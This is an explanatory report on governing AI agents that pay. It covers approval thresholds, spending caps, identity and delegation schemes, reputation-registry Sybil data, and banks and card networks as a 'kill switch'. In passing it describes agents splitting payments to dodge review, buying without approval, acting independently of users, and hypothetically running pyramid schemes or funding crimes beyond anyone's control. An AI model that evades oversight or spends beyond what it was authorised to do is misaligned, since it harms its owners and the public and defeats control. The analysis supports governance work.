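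Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents a loss. Let b be the share of purchases that are bad, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, L the loss from each bad purchase and a the cost of a review. Reviewing pays for itself when:

b × c × L > a

At $30 an hour, a one-minute review costs 50 cents. If an alert reviewer catches 80% of bad purchases and each one wastes its full price, reviewing $5 purchases saves money only if more than 12.5% of them are bad. For $500 purchases, the threshold is 0.125%. If fatigue reduces the share caught to 20%, these thresholds rise to 50% and 0.5%.

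The numbers are invented, but they show why approval suits large purchases better than small ones. Fewer requests also help the reviewer stay alert. The firm might require approval only for purchases of $50 or more, as long as it also tracks the total paid to each seller. Otherwise, an agent could avoid review by splitting a $500 purchase into payments of $49.

Frequent approval requests also reduce the speed that makes agents useful. Futurism complained that Operator could get ice cream delivered but needed guidance and permission along the way. Operator also bought Fowler's eggs without asking, so users could be interrupted and still not be reliably protected from purchases they hadn't approved.

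Spending limits set in advance delay an agent much less than requiring approval for every purchase. In the earlier example, 20 four-hour waits for approval brought the job to 120 hours. If the firm sets limits at the start and only two purchases fall outside them, the agent waits eight hours and finishes the job in 48. That is 2.5 times as fast as asking every time, while an agent that never had to ask would be 3 times as fast.

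A firm can therefore limit its losses and still keep most of the speed, so spending limits alone won't do much to slow the wider effects of agents with money. An owner who wants an agent to buy as much computing power as possible can set a very high cap, and an agent that no identifiable person controls has nobody to set one. A bank or seller could impose its own cap, but to apply it across several agents it would have to know which ones share an owner.

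## Identity checks and know-your-agent rules

A bank can treat several agents as one customer only if it knows that the same customer owns them. Financial firms already have a legal duty, called know your customer (KYC), to establish who their customers are. A bank typically asks a person for a name, address and date of birth and compares them with an official document. If the customer is a company, the bank also asks who owns and controls it.

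KYC identifies the owner of a bank account, but not who or what is using it today. When the market-research firm's agent pays $5 for a dataset, the bank knows the account belongs to the firm, but not whether the firm's agent or a thief's program sent the instruction, or whether any employee allowed it. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that banks built their checks around people who explicitly approve transactions, and their fraud models around human habits. Such a model could flag an agent that buys forty tables at three in the morning as a thief. The seller knows even less than the bank. If the payment comes over x402, the seller sees a valid signature from a blockchain address.

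Some companies have responded by keeping agents out. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, two weeks after its launch in September 2026. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself as an AI agent while browsing. Meta replied that the user approves every transaction, but the approval happens inside Muse, where Amazon can't see it. Amazon has its own shopping agent, so it may also have had commercial reasons for the block, and might keep it in place even if Muse identified itself. JPMorgan also bars outside agents from its customers' accounts.

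### Four checks that can fail separately

Know your agent (KYA) is the usual name for checks that would fill this gap. People use it for at least four different checks:

- which software is acting
- who operates it
- what its principal authorised
- whether a real person or firm stands behind it

In the purchase of the $5 dataset, any one of these can fail while the other three pass:

| Check that fails | What could have happened |
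|---|---|
| Software | The operator says it is running an audited agent, but it has switched to a cheaper, untested one |
| Operator | The firm's usual agent, with a valid permission, is running on the server of a contractor nobody can trace |
| Authorisation | The firm's agent buys the dataset a day after its permission expired |
| Real person or firm | A known operator runs an approved agent for a customer who signed up with a stolen company identity |

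Sellers don't all need the same checks. A seller that receives an irreversible $5 payment before sending a file may not need any. A seller that accepts cards has more reason to ask what the firm using the agent authorised, because the firm could later dispute the charge. If an agent is flooding a seller's server with requests, the seller mainly wants to reach the operator, who can switch the agent off.

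Identity checks help establish who is responsible for an agent, but they do not make its behaviour safe. An agent that passes all four checks can still buy the wrong dataset because of hidden text on a web page. People knew that Nik Pash was behind the agent Lobstar Wilde, but it still sent a stranger all 52 million of its tokens.

Holding people responsible for their agents can improve behaviour indirectly. Suppose a fraudster can make $5,000 with an agent and would have to pay $20,000 if caught. If the chance of being traced is 1%, the expected penalty is $200 and the fraud is worth trying. A 50% chance raises the expected penalty to $10,000, which is more than the fraud would make. An operator that has to pay for its agent's accidents also has a reason to test the agent properly. But none of this stops an attacker who uses a stolen identity.

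### An ID for each running agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed giving each agent an identifier and an "agent card" with further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed a more detailed version, in which an ID consists of a unique identifier and a set of attributes. These can include a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and links to any agents that created it or that it created.

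Each ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly one chat session or one run of a job. This is much narrower than identifying the model. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

The company that runs the agent would normally create the ID and sign it. Before relying on the ID, the seller needs to know that nobody has altered it, that the named company issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Without the last check, an attacker could attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to the agent's outputs, using existing methods for recording where digital content came from. The seller also has to trust the company, and a valid signature doesn't show that the company is trustworthy.

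An ID is most useful when an agent deals with many services. If the agent malfunctions and floods a seller with requests, that seller can block its account, but the agent can move on to another seller. With a common ID, both sellers could report the same agent to its operator.

IDs could also link an agent to other agents it starts. Chan and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent that starts several others, perhaps at different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records their IDs, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. But a user could break the link by copying the instructions into a new session by hand, or avoid IDs by running the agents without a company's help.

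In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent's ID could carry certificates, which are signed claims about, for example, the agent's tools or how much human review it gets. They also propose binding an agent to a legal identity, as a licence plate connects a car to its owner. They leave open when to revoke a certificate, which is difficult to decide because a claim about an agent's behaviour can become outdated as the agent keeps running.

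Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman (2009) found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Dishonest sellers had more to gain from the certificate than honest sellers who already had good reputations.

### Proof of what the user allowed

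Websites already use a protocol called OAuth 2.0 to give software limited permission. For example, a person can allow a calendar app to read a booking held by an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth suits agents poorly because it assumes that a person is present to consent and that one program is dealing with one service. Without changes, developers have to let the agent impersonate the user or give it a key with far too much access.

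South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend these protocols with three linked tokens:

1. The user's ID token identifies the person. The login provider signs it, as it does for ordinary logins.
2. The agent's ID token describes the agent, which the user has registered with the same provider.
3. The delegation token states what the agent may do. The user signs it, and it refers to both of the other tokens, for example by including their hashes.

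For the bicycle report, an employee could sign a delegation token that lets the agent buy data for up to $20 until Friday. The seller would check her signature, the deadline and the limit, and ask the provider whether her identity and the agent's were valid. Delegation tokens do much the same job as payment mandates, but they could also let an agent read a calendar or log in to a hospital's website.

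The token can include an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it. If the employee cancels the permission on Wednesday, a seller that checks this address will refuse the agent, but one that checks only the signature and the deadline will keep accepting it until Friday. Shorter deadlines are therefore safer, though the employee has to renew the permission more often.

Permission is harder to trace when one agent hires another. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, requires services to check the whole chain of permissions, and no agent can pass on more permission than it has. The separate limits of several helpers could still add up to more than the first agent's limit. As of April 2026, according to *AI Identity*, no widely used token format carried a chain of permissions that a seller could verify.

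GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind the worldwide company codes called Legal Entity Identifiers, proposes credentials that connect an agent to a company and prove what the company authorised. These would help with the stolen company identity in the table above if the issuer had checked the company properly.

### Visa's protocol and proof of personhood

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other bots. The agent's software signs each web request with a private key. The signature covers the shop's address and the page, so a thief can't reuse it at another shop. Like an x402 authorisation, it also includes a time limit and a nonce, so a thief can't reuse it the next day. The shop finds the matching public key in a directory and checks the signature. Removing a key from the directory would stop shops from accepting new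 requests signed with it.

The signature is strongest as evidence of which agent is calling and who vouches for it, but it can't show that the agent understood its instructions. Visa handles permission to pay separately. The Paypers' *Agentic commerce does not threaten the rails, it threatens the toll* describes Visa's payment credentials for agents, which come with identity and spending controls. It also describes Mastercard's equivalent, which adds an agent identifier, limits and an expiry date to a card token.

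A proof-of-personhood credential shows only that its holder is a real person. A government or another trusted issuer checks this and gives each person one signed credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name, and can use a different pseudonym on each site. The issuer can cancel the credential or let it expire. Chan and colleagues (2024) note that the credential doesn't identify an AI system. A person could attach the same credential to a careful shopping agent and a fraudulent one.

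The company Proof goes much further with its x401 protocol, which, according to Daodu, lets a website demand an identity checked against a government document and a biometric signature before it approves a transaction. This gives the website better evidence of who is responsible but seems excessive for buying a $5 dataset.

These proposals ask a seller to trust different people:

| Proposal | What is signed | Who signs | How it ends |
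|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Identifier and facts about one running agent | Usually the company running it | Unsettled; services can block the ID |
| Delegation token | What the agent may do | The user | Expiry or revocation by the user |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Each web request | The agent's software | Expiry within a short time, or removal of the key |
| Personhood credential | That the holder is a real person | A government or other issuer | Expiry or cancellation by the issuer |

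### A public registry that anyone can join

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain that lets them get an identity without approval from a company or government. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry collects scores from customers. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by the time of the study.

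Whoever registers an agent signs the transaction with a wallet key. The registration is a token that the owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good reputation along with its number. Changing the address that receives the agent's income requires a signature from the new address. A customer signs each piece of feedback and can revoke it later, which marks the record as withdrawn without deleting it. No central authority can cancel an agent's identity.

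Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the linked files and looked for groups of reviewers acting together as Sybils, meaning false identities controlled by one person.

| Finding | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
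| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removing Sybils | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The percentages in the second row imply that roughly 12,000 of about 173,000 agents, or 7%, were working. Many of the others were placeholders. On Ethereum, more than half the registrations had no link to a file, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half the agents. The top 1% of wallets there owned 58.5% of the agents. The number of registered agents is therefore a poor measure of how many are in business.

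The fake reviews affected the displayed reputations of 96.2% of rated agents on Base but only 26.4% on Ethereum, where they did less damage than the share of Sybil reviewers would suggest. Identifying Sybils by their behaviour can wrongly flag genuine reviewers, just as it can wrongly flag genuine x402 payers. But the registry would be easy to abuse even if many of the flagged reviewers were genuine.

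Customers can score different things. If one records 99% uptime as 99 and another records a successful job as 1, the average is 50, which measures neither uptime nor success. The registry prevents an agent's owner from rating it with the same wallet, but the owner can open another one. Reviewers also don't have to show that they ever used the agent.

Suppose an agent has n honest ratings with an average of h, on a scale whose maximum is M. To raise the average to t, its owner needs this many fake ratings at the maximum:

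k = n(t − h)/(M − t)

An agent with 100 honest ratings averaging 40 out of 100 would need 500 fake perfect ratings to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. If each fake rating costs that much, all 500 would cost $27.50 on Ethereum and $1.35 on Base, where one extra $5 sale would more than cover the expense.

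Requiring proof of payment with each rating would help only a little, because the owner could pay the agent from a second wallet and get the money back, as many x402 users already appear to do. At Coinbase's fee of $0.001 per payment, 500 such payments would add 50 cents to the owner's costs. A limit of one rating per verified person would be much more effective, because the owner would have to recruit 500 people or obtain 500 false identities. But the registry would then depend on an issuer to decide who counts as a person, which the registry's designers wanted to avoid.

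Jin and colleagues found much larger numbers on 3 August, with 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 blockchains. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, about one record for every 20 agents. Base had 10.5% of the identities and 79% of the feedback, about ten records per agent.

On the three blockchains in the earlier study, feedback had grown from a little over 150,000 records in May to about 434,000. Jin and colleagues treat feedback as a sign that people are using the reputation system. That is literally true, but they didn't test for Sybils, and most of the growth was on Base, where Xiong and colleagues had flagged nine in ten reviewers as Sybils.

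The two studies also report different numbers of agents. Jin and colleagues found 40,591 identities on Base and 29,172 on Ethereum, fewer than Xiong and colleagues had counted there almost three months earlier. Registrations don't normally disappear from a blockchain, so the most likely explanation is that Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public registry service, which may have left some out, while Xiong and colleagues counted the blockchain records directly.

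### Who is asking for KYA

Davidovic and Tourpe want regulators to consider moving from know-your-customer (KYC) rules towards know-your-agent (KYA) rules, which would require financial bots to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. They also want checks on the authority a user has given an agent. They advise payment networks to build global registries that verify agents, score their reputations and monitor for fraud. Their note doesn't represent the IMF's official position, and they present it as a way to frame questions while few people use agents for payments.

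ERC-8004 could help systems decide which agents to admit. Studies suggest that its reputation scores aren't ready for this use, although its identity numbers could still be useful alongside other evidence.

Advisers known as the Champions have made a more formal request to the British government. Their recommendations, in the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* it published on 14 July 2026, call for a "trust framework" for payments by agents. The framework would include KYA protocols, which the plan defines as "standardised identity and verification frameworks specifically designed for AI and autonomous software agents". Its other parts would cover liability and technical standards for authentication between machines.

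Under the plan, industry would first lead work on practical standards, possibly with help from a neutral body such as the Centre for Finance, Innovation and Technology. Government and regulators would support this work and change the law where necessary. In its *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) announcement, the UK government accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Treasury opened its consultation on payment rules the same day. Accepting the recommendations commits the government to further work but doesn't yet require any agent to carry an ID.

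In a May 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Munday asks whether a central body should make agent identity compulsory. He raises the question mainly because card networks and blockchains are developing identity systems that don't work together. He compares the idea to know-your-customer (KYC) rules, where the authorities set principles and private companies carry out the checks. He doesn't answer the question, and the views are his own.

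As a compromise based on the comparison with KYC, an authority could require payment companies to be able to find the person or firm responsible for an agent, without specifying the technology. But this would cover only some of the four checks. A seller would still not know what the agent's owner had authorised, for example. The Champions' definition of KYA also doesn't specify which checks it includes.

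Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend only limited experiments with IDs for AI agents. They think IDs make most sense where agents can do a lot of damage, such as in large financial transactions. Services could slow down agents without IDs instead of refusing them.

### Objections to KYA

The Clifford Chance roundtable described agent identity as a clash between the internet's privacy norms and banks' need to identify people. If an agent uses the same ID with every seller, its purchases can reveal a lot about its owner. Someone who saw all of our agent's purchases could work out what the market-research firm was investigating and for whom. A leak of such records could be much worse for a whistleblower. Criminals could also use the records to find agents worth attacking.

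South and colleagues reply that a user can disclose only the facts a seller needs. The seller might learn that a registered company had authorised $20 of data purchases, but not which company. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the company's name and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a criminal investigation. This protects the company from curious sellers, but someone has to decide what counts as a good reason, and hackers might steal the stored names or a government might demand them.

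Privacy can weaken the protection too. If an agent shows every seller a different pseudonym, sellers can't easily tell that the same agent cheated them all. The intermediary could still connect their complaints, but only if it is given more information.

People who run their own agents could lose access if services accept only IDs from large AI companies. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest something like Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. A student or a two-person business could then afford an ID, but a fraudster could just as easily get 500. The ID could show that the same agent had returned, but not that a real person was responsible for it. Small developers would still need an affordable way to prove that, at least for larger payments.

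The cost of identity checks per purchase depends on how often they are repeated. Suppose it costs $2 to verify a person or firm. That is 40% of the price of a $5 dataset and 2,000 times the price of a $0.001 request, so repeating the check at every sale would make small payments pointless. If the agent can reuse the result for 10,000 purchases, the cost falls to $0.0002 per purchase.

An agent that had to wait a day for each new seller to approve it would lose much of the time a wallet saves. With a credential that many sellers accept, it could buy from a new seller within seconds, perhaps even from sellers that now block agents. KYA could therefore speed up or slow the spread of agents, depending on whether companies recognise each other's checks.

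They may have reasons not to. The article in The Paypers argues that Visa and Mastercard are using agent credentials to become "something harder to skip". If most shops relied on one network's list of approved agents, that network could charge for a place on it or favour its partners. A small developer might then need the network's permission even for work that didn't involve a card.

The card networks do have relevant experience, since they already deal with fraud and disputed payments between strangers. American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table* warns that companies are building ways for agents to pay faster than ways to verify them, and waiting for a perfect neutral standard would prolong that gap. Both networks also support AP2, an open protocol, though access to it could still be restricted.

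Several competing issuers could limit the networks' control if sellers could check every issuer's credentials in the same way. But a careless issuer could attract the worst customers, as TRUSTe apparently did. Someone would have to inspect the issuers and remove the bad ones, which is a stronger reason for a public authority than the need for a common file format.

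## Control through banks, card networks and stablecoin issuers

Knowing who owns an agent is useful only if somebody can stop it from spending. Banks and card networks refuse payments every day, and Denton proposes using this power to govern agents. He points out that an agent may have no physical off-switch, because it can run on several cloud services in several countries, but its payments pass through far fewer places.

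Payments are easy to measure because each one has an amount, and the companies that carry them can see and refuse them. Denton draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that global networks grow around a few hubs and that whoever controls a hub can watch and block what passes through it. Governments already rely on this when they require banks, card networks and exchanges to look for money laundering and enforce sanctions. Denton argues that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes unwanted behaviour difficult enough.

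He suggests that cutting off agents' access to companies such as Visa and Stripe could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'" for agents that depend on them. Most agents would not shut down if they lost this access. The market-research firm's agent, for example, would keep running without a wallet because the firm pays for its server. A bank could stop it only by refusing the firm's own payments to the hosting company.

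### Denton's five measures

Denton wants a two-tier system in which people keep their current freedom over their money and agents face extra rules. He lists five possible measures without detail, but the bicycle report suggests what each might involve.

Under wallet registration, a firm would tell an authority which wallet its agent controls. Most of the other measures depend on this, because a bank can't apply special rules to agents without knowing which customers are agents. But a blockchain accepts any transaction with a valid signature, so an unregistered wallet works just as well until its owner deals with a company that checks the register.

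**Managed software access.** A bank could give the agent its own connection with narrow permissions, such as reading a balance and paying three listed suppliers, so nobody has to share a password. The American Bazaar reported in June 2026 that Morgan Stanley would let corporate clients' agents retrieve information from ShareWorks and Equity Edge, its platforms for managing employee stock plans. This is a modest version, since retrieving information is much less risky than moving money.

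Limits on the purpose and value of an agent's payments resemble an owner's spending limits, except that the owner can't raise them. A bank can easily enforce a limit on value. Purpose is harder to check, because $50 of computing power looks the same on a bank statement whether the agent uses it to write a report or to attack a hospital.

**Flagging unusual activity.** Suppose 100 out of a million agents are dangerous, and a monitoring system flags 90% of them and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 dangerous agents and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged agents would be dangerous. A bank with such a system should hold the payment and ask the owner about it before doing anything more drastic.

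An authority that waits for an emergency before working out its powers to cut agents off would be too late, because an agent that pays once a second makes 86,400 payments in a day. But a blunt cut-off could also do harm. If a central bank blocked every agent from one provider because some had malfunctioned, it might stop a hospital's order for supplies.

Denton leaves open who should hold these powers. Central banks might handle threats to financial stability, while consumer regulators register wallets and industry bodies set standards for software access. Alternatively, a new authority could do all three. He calls the approach "reversible unhobbling" because authorities could relax the rules if the fears prove exaggerated. That is an advantage over a ban, although institutions don't always give up powers they no longer need.

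### Payments compared with chips

This proposal is modeled on the control of computing power. Training the most capable AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few firms can make. Denton describes computing power as detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated, and says payments have the same properties. He cites the EU's AI Act and a since-rescinded American executive order as examples of rules that use computing power as a control point.

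Chip controls work mainly before a model exists and do much less about a model that anyone can already download. Payment controls apply after deployment and to any model, however its developer trained it. Denton expects this later stage to become about as important as training, especially as the underlying models improve.

In other respects, restricting payments is a weaker form of control than restricting computing power. A developer with ten times as much computing power can generally train a more capable model, but an agent that spends ten times as much money may just be buying something more expensive, such as bicycles instead of data about bicycles. The amount spent is therefore a poor guide to danger. Payment methods are also easier to replace than chips. A company that can't buy advanced chips would need many years to learn to make them, while an agent refused by a card network might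 be able to pay with a stablecoin a few seconds later.

Chip rules also affect relatively few companies, while payment rules would reach every household that lets software pay a bill. The two controls can work together because a hosting company can switch off an agent even if its payments still go through.

### Why cryptocurrency weakens this control

Marino and Juels also describe banks as a chokepoint, which is why cryptocurrency worries them. They argue that cryptocurrency lets agents cause harm in three ways that ordinary money does not, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. In their running example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme in a smart contract.

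Autonomy here means that other people can't stop the agent's transactions. It comes from what Marino and Juels call sovereignty, which means that no bank or government has to approve a transfer on a blockchain. Because the ledger is immutable, nobody can undo the transfer afterwards. In the example, the authorities couldn't remove the pyramid scheme, which might go on attracting victims after the agent had stopped. An agent could also earn money through ordinary, legal trading and later spend it on an attack, and there would be nothing suspicious to block until then.

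A blockchain shows addresses and not names, so the police could see every payment into the scheme without learning which agent created it. Researchers would also find it hard to count how many such schemes agents were running, because an agent's transactions look like a person's. That would make it hard to judge how strong the response should be.

Trustless transactions make payment automatic. A smart contract guarantees the payment, so the parties don't need to trust each other. An agent could offer a reward for a crime, and a stranger could earn it without knowing that an AI system was behind the offer, perhaps long after the operator had shut the agent down. But the contract needs confirmation that its conditions have been met. For events outside the blockchain, this comes from a service called an oracle, and the people who run it could refuse to report on crimes.

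Marino and Juels set out three objections to their own position and accept that such views are often reasonable:

- Blockchains are easier to control than this account implies. Exchanges can identify customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and investigators can use the public ledger to trace payments. Some contracts have a built-in way to halt them, and the Ethereum blockchain has undergone a rollback at least once.
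- People may have exaggerated the underlying dangers of AI error, misuse and misalignment (an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend), or better safety training may solve them.
- The harms may be familiar blockchain crimes with a new kind of perpetrator.

The paper answers the last objection by pointing out that agents can operate in large numbers, make mistakes, seek money as a step towards other goals, and acquire dangerous abilities unexpectedly. This is a good argument that agents could make the harms much more common, but a less convincing one that the harms are "categorically new", since a human fraudster can already launch a contract that nobody can remove. None of the paper's three opening incidents (Lobstar Wilde's tip, the AIXBT theft and the mining at Alibaba) involved an agent using a blockchain to escape people who were trying to stop it.

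Denton relies on the gaps described in the first objection. He expects control to survive at on-ramps and off-ramps, where people exchange ordinary money for cryptocurrency and back, and large exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become chokepoints. Marino and Juels agree that these are the places where control is possible, so the dispute is mostly about how much an agent can do without using them.

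### What a stablecoin issuer can freeze

The answer depends on which money the agent has and who holds the keys:

| Where the agent's money is | Who can refuse a payment | Who can freeze the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The bank | The bank |
| Stablecoins in a custodial wallet | The wallet company | The wallet company or the issuer |
| Stablecoins, with agent-held keys | The issuer, if it has already frozen either address | The issuer |
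| Bitcoin, with agent-held keys | Nobody with authority over the whole network | Nobody |

The smart contracts of the main stablecoins let the issuer freeze tokens. The issuer adds an address to a list, and the contract then rejects transfers from that address, so the holder can't spend the tokens there. Issuers use this power regularly. Tether has reported freezing billions of dollars' worth of its tokens, and Circle has frozen far less. Neither company appears to have said how many of the frozen addresses belonged to AI agents, and they may not know.

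This is strong evidence against treating all cryptocurrency as beyond control. But Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite these powers. An issuer normally acts after somebody has identified an address and asked for a freeze, and by then much of the money may be gone. If an agent starts with a balance B and spends s a day, and the freeze comes after d days, the issuer catches:

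B − s × d

If an agent has $10,000 and spends $500 a day, freezing its funds after a week blocks the remaining $6,500. If it spends $2,000 a day, the money runs out in five days and there is nothing left to freeze. Freezing therefore works best against an agent that has built up savings, such as one that earns more than it spends, and does little against one that spends its money as soon as it arrives.

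Marino and Juels suggest that platforms with these powers could ask for proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan, when a transaction looks unusual. An issuer that did this would catch some payments in time, but it would be approving payments much as a bank does, with the same delays and false alarms.

### How much an agent can buy without an off-ramp

An agent needs an off-ramp only when it deals with someone who insists on ordinary money. For a physical business, that is nearly everyone it pays. At Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, rent and wages cost far more than the AI models did, and landlords and employees rarely accept stablecoins.

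An agent that writes bicycle reports, by contrast, needs data, a model and a server, and some sellers of each accept stablecoins. But the market still looks small, since Ling and colleagues could trace only about $20,000 a month to listed services in their x402 census. Agents may buy more through ordinary stablecoin transfers, which the census doesn't cover. Even so, Denton seems right for now that most meaningful economic activity still involves regulated finance.

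Exchanges also identify different people at each ramp. At the on-ramp, an exchange usually checks the owner who buys stablecoins for the agent, but an agent that earns stablecoins from its customers doesn't need an on-ramp. At the off-ramp, the exchange usually identifies the seller. If our dataset seller cashes in $900 of stablecoins a month to pay its staff, the exchange learns the seller's name and perhaps nothing about the agents that paid it. Checks at the off-ramp can put pressure on a company that knowingly serves criminals, but they happen too late to stop a particular agent from getting its data.

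Marino and Juels expect the growing use of stablecoins to reduce the need for off-ramps, because people can spend the tokens directly. How much control this removes depends on how stablecoins are used. If sellers keep them and use them to pay their own suppliers, fewer payments will pass through a regulated company. If agents instead pay through firms like BVNK, which can pass ordinary currency to the seller, stablecoin use could grow with a regulated company still handling each purchase.

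Facilitators in x402 seem to support Denton's prediction that hubs form even in decentralised systems. On Base, 30 of them submitted about 97% of the USDC transfers made with signed authorisations. But sellers don't have to use them. Circle has more control over these payments because they were all made in USDC, which only Circle can issue. Agents could switch to another stablecoin, but only where sellers accept it.

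All of these controls depend on how well companies apply them, and some exchanges and issuers check their customers poorly or operate where regulators require little of them. A determined criminal may well find such a company. The controls would still affect the much larger number of agents whose owners want to deal with ordinary businesses.

### American banks block outside agents

Major American banks had been preventing outside AI agents from operating inside customer accounts and making transactions, according to *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, a Reuters report by Nair, Basil and colleagues published on 22 October 2026. The report relied partly on two unnamed people, but some executives had already spoken publicly. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan".

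The companies did not all do the same thing, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* show:

| Company | Policy on outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not act inside accounts | Share read-only data through approved companies |
| Citigroup | May not log in or make transactions | Share limited read-only data |
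| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Use Schwab's own AI assistant; the company is developing read-only connections for others |
| Bank of America | Limits access to deposits while it works out who is liable | Approve payments themselves |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them under terms effective 24 November, but may cut them off | Use an agent at their own risk |

The strongest safety argument for refusing shared passwords is that when a customer gives an agent her password, the bank's systems can't reliably tell the two apart. National Law Review notes that the agent gets all of her permissions, with no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. The bank then couldn't apply Denton's caps or flag agents' payments, so refusing shared passwords fits well with his proposal.

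There is much less evidence of actual harm. The Reuters report followed one by Axios, which said some agents seemed to have acted independently of their users' instructions. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* adds that some had contacted call centres, but that the Axios report did not establish any financial losses. Morgan Stanley also blocks outside agents, although it told Axios that it hadn't seen rogue ones on its platforms. Between 10 and 20 times a week, Schwab stops agents that try to move client money. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told reporters that this was "not many", though the count can include only the agents Schwab recognises. Still, the companies seem to have acted mainly because of what they expect agents to do.

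Banks also have a lot of money to protect. The Paypers cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. This is an extreme case, because agents would have to move every dollar or force the banks to match the higher rate. Paying 3% on a tenth of the deposits would cost them about $4.7 billion a year.

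Banks knew about this threat before the restrictions. Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025) had reported McKinsey's warning a year earlier. Banks could also lose touch with their customers. Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco warns in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* that people may open an AI agent instead of their bank's app.

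### Amazon's blocks on shopping agents

A seller can refuse an agent even when the payment system would accept it. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports that Muse pays with a single-use card number generated by Stripe's Link service, but Amazon blocked it in September 2026. Customers who tried to use Muse saw a warning that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. Bishop's (2026) *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its site from Muse entirely.

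Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself, and also said that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, and that a separate monitoring agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends online. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and an independent security test would be more useful than either.

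Amazon's own Buy for Me feature shops on other companies' websites. Amazon says the feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so its demand that Muse identify itself is consistent with how it says its own tool works. Its complaint that Meta didn't ask permission first is less consistent, because Buy for Me includes brands unless they opt out.

Amazon had earlier sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. It filed the suit in November 2025 and won a temporary ban in March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to protect advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads on Amazon's pages. An appeals court overturned the ban in August, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI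 Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The judges also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). But they were deciding whether Perplexity had probably broken anti-hacking laws, not whether Amazon must serve agents. Amazon blocked Muse the following month. A large seller can still keep agents out by technical means after losing in court.

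### Separating safety from competition

It is hard to tell whether banks are acting to protect their profits or their stability, partly because losing deposits threatens both. If agents moved $1 billion out of a bank in an afternoon, its managers would worry about profit margins, and its regulator would worry about whether the bank had enough cash.

Banks that block AI agents on security grounds might eventually admit them for a fee. JPMorgan has made similar deals with data companies, which connect bank accounts to budgeting and payment apps. These companies used to collect customers' data without paying the bank, and lenders complained about both data security and compensation. CNA's *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* reported in November 2025 that several of the companies had agreed to pay, though less than JPMorgan first wanted. A fee for agents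 might cover the real cost of secure connections, or it might be high enough to discourage agents that move deposits to rivals.

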